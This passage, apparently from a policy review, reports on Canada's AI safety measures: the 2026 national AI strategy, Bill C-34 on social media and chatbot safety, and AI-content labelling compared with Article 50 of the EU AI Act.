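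The main safety commitment in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would track emerging risks and evaluate models. The government also promised a certification program for trustworthy AI products, work with frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats, and new privacy and online safety laws. It justifies these measures largely as a way to build trust so that more people will use AI, and it aims to raise business adoption from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The strategy contains nothing like a pause, though it reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

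The complaint about consultation also returned. Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) reports that the centre joined 40 other organizations and more than 120 individuals in opposing the government's 30-day comment period on the strategy. The government later said it had received more than 11,000 submissions, so many people took part, though the number shows little about how much influence they had.

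Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed six days after the strategy. The Government of Canada (2026) said it would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the regulator as independent, which partly answers Scassa's earlier objection. According to the same overview, the bill would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and require chatbot services to intervene in crises.

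Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada, which had supported the pause letter, called the bill a good first step but cautioned that its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations, much as he had criticized AIDA three years earlier.

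Bill C-34 is not yet law. The Commons heritage committee was still holding hearings when Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, described his testimony there at the start of December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes to the bill. A separate privacy bill, C-36, has had its first reading, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*. Together, the two bills address C-27's privacy reforms and a small part of what AIDA would have covered.

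Pisano welcomed the strategy on the day of its release. In Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), she says it reflects values Mila has always championed, including "the safety and responsible deployment of AI", and that Canada must carry it out "with an acute sense of urgency". She had used similar language in 2023 about the need for a law. Her comment on the strategy does not mention legislation, labels or AIDA, but this is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, because the comment is a short quotation in a press release from an institute that receives federal funding.

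### Where mandatory labelling stands

Canada has no general law in force that requires labels on AI-generated content. In the strategy, the government says only that it will "work on" transparency, including watermarking. Bill C-34 would require social media services to label deepfakes and harmful content that bots amplify, according to *Everything at Once*, an analysis of the bill. DLA Piper adds that the bill would bar chatbots from posing as humans, which is close to the offence Pisano had in mind in 2023. But the labelling duty would fall on the services that carry a fake, and they would have to detect it first. Detection is much easier if the image generator has already marked its output.

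The EU has such a rule. Article 50 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made them, and people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although an amendment gave developers of systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks.

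For text, the EU rule is usefully narrower than Pisano's proposal. It requires disclosure only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. An email asking an airline for a refund would not need a notice. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which was the other EU measure she had praised.

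### Training after the letter

No major lab paused, and companies have kept training larger models. The Canadian debate in 2023 was mostly about chatbots. By June 2026, one reason the Government of Canada gave for telling Canadians which systems are safe to use was the "growing adoption of agentic AI", which carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

Neither AIDA nor Bill C-34 would have set a limit on training larger models. Ottawa has sought international measures to address the most advanced AI. Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have been promoting a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. Canada has also joined an international declaration on AI safety, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* questions how much the declaration can achieve.
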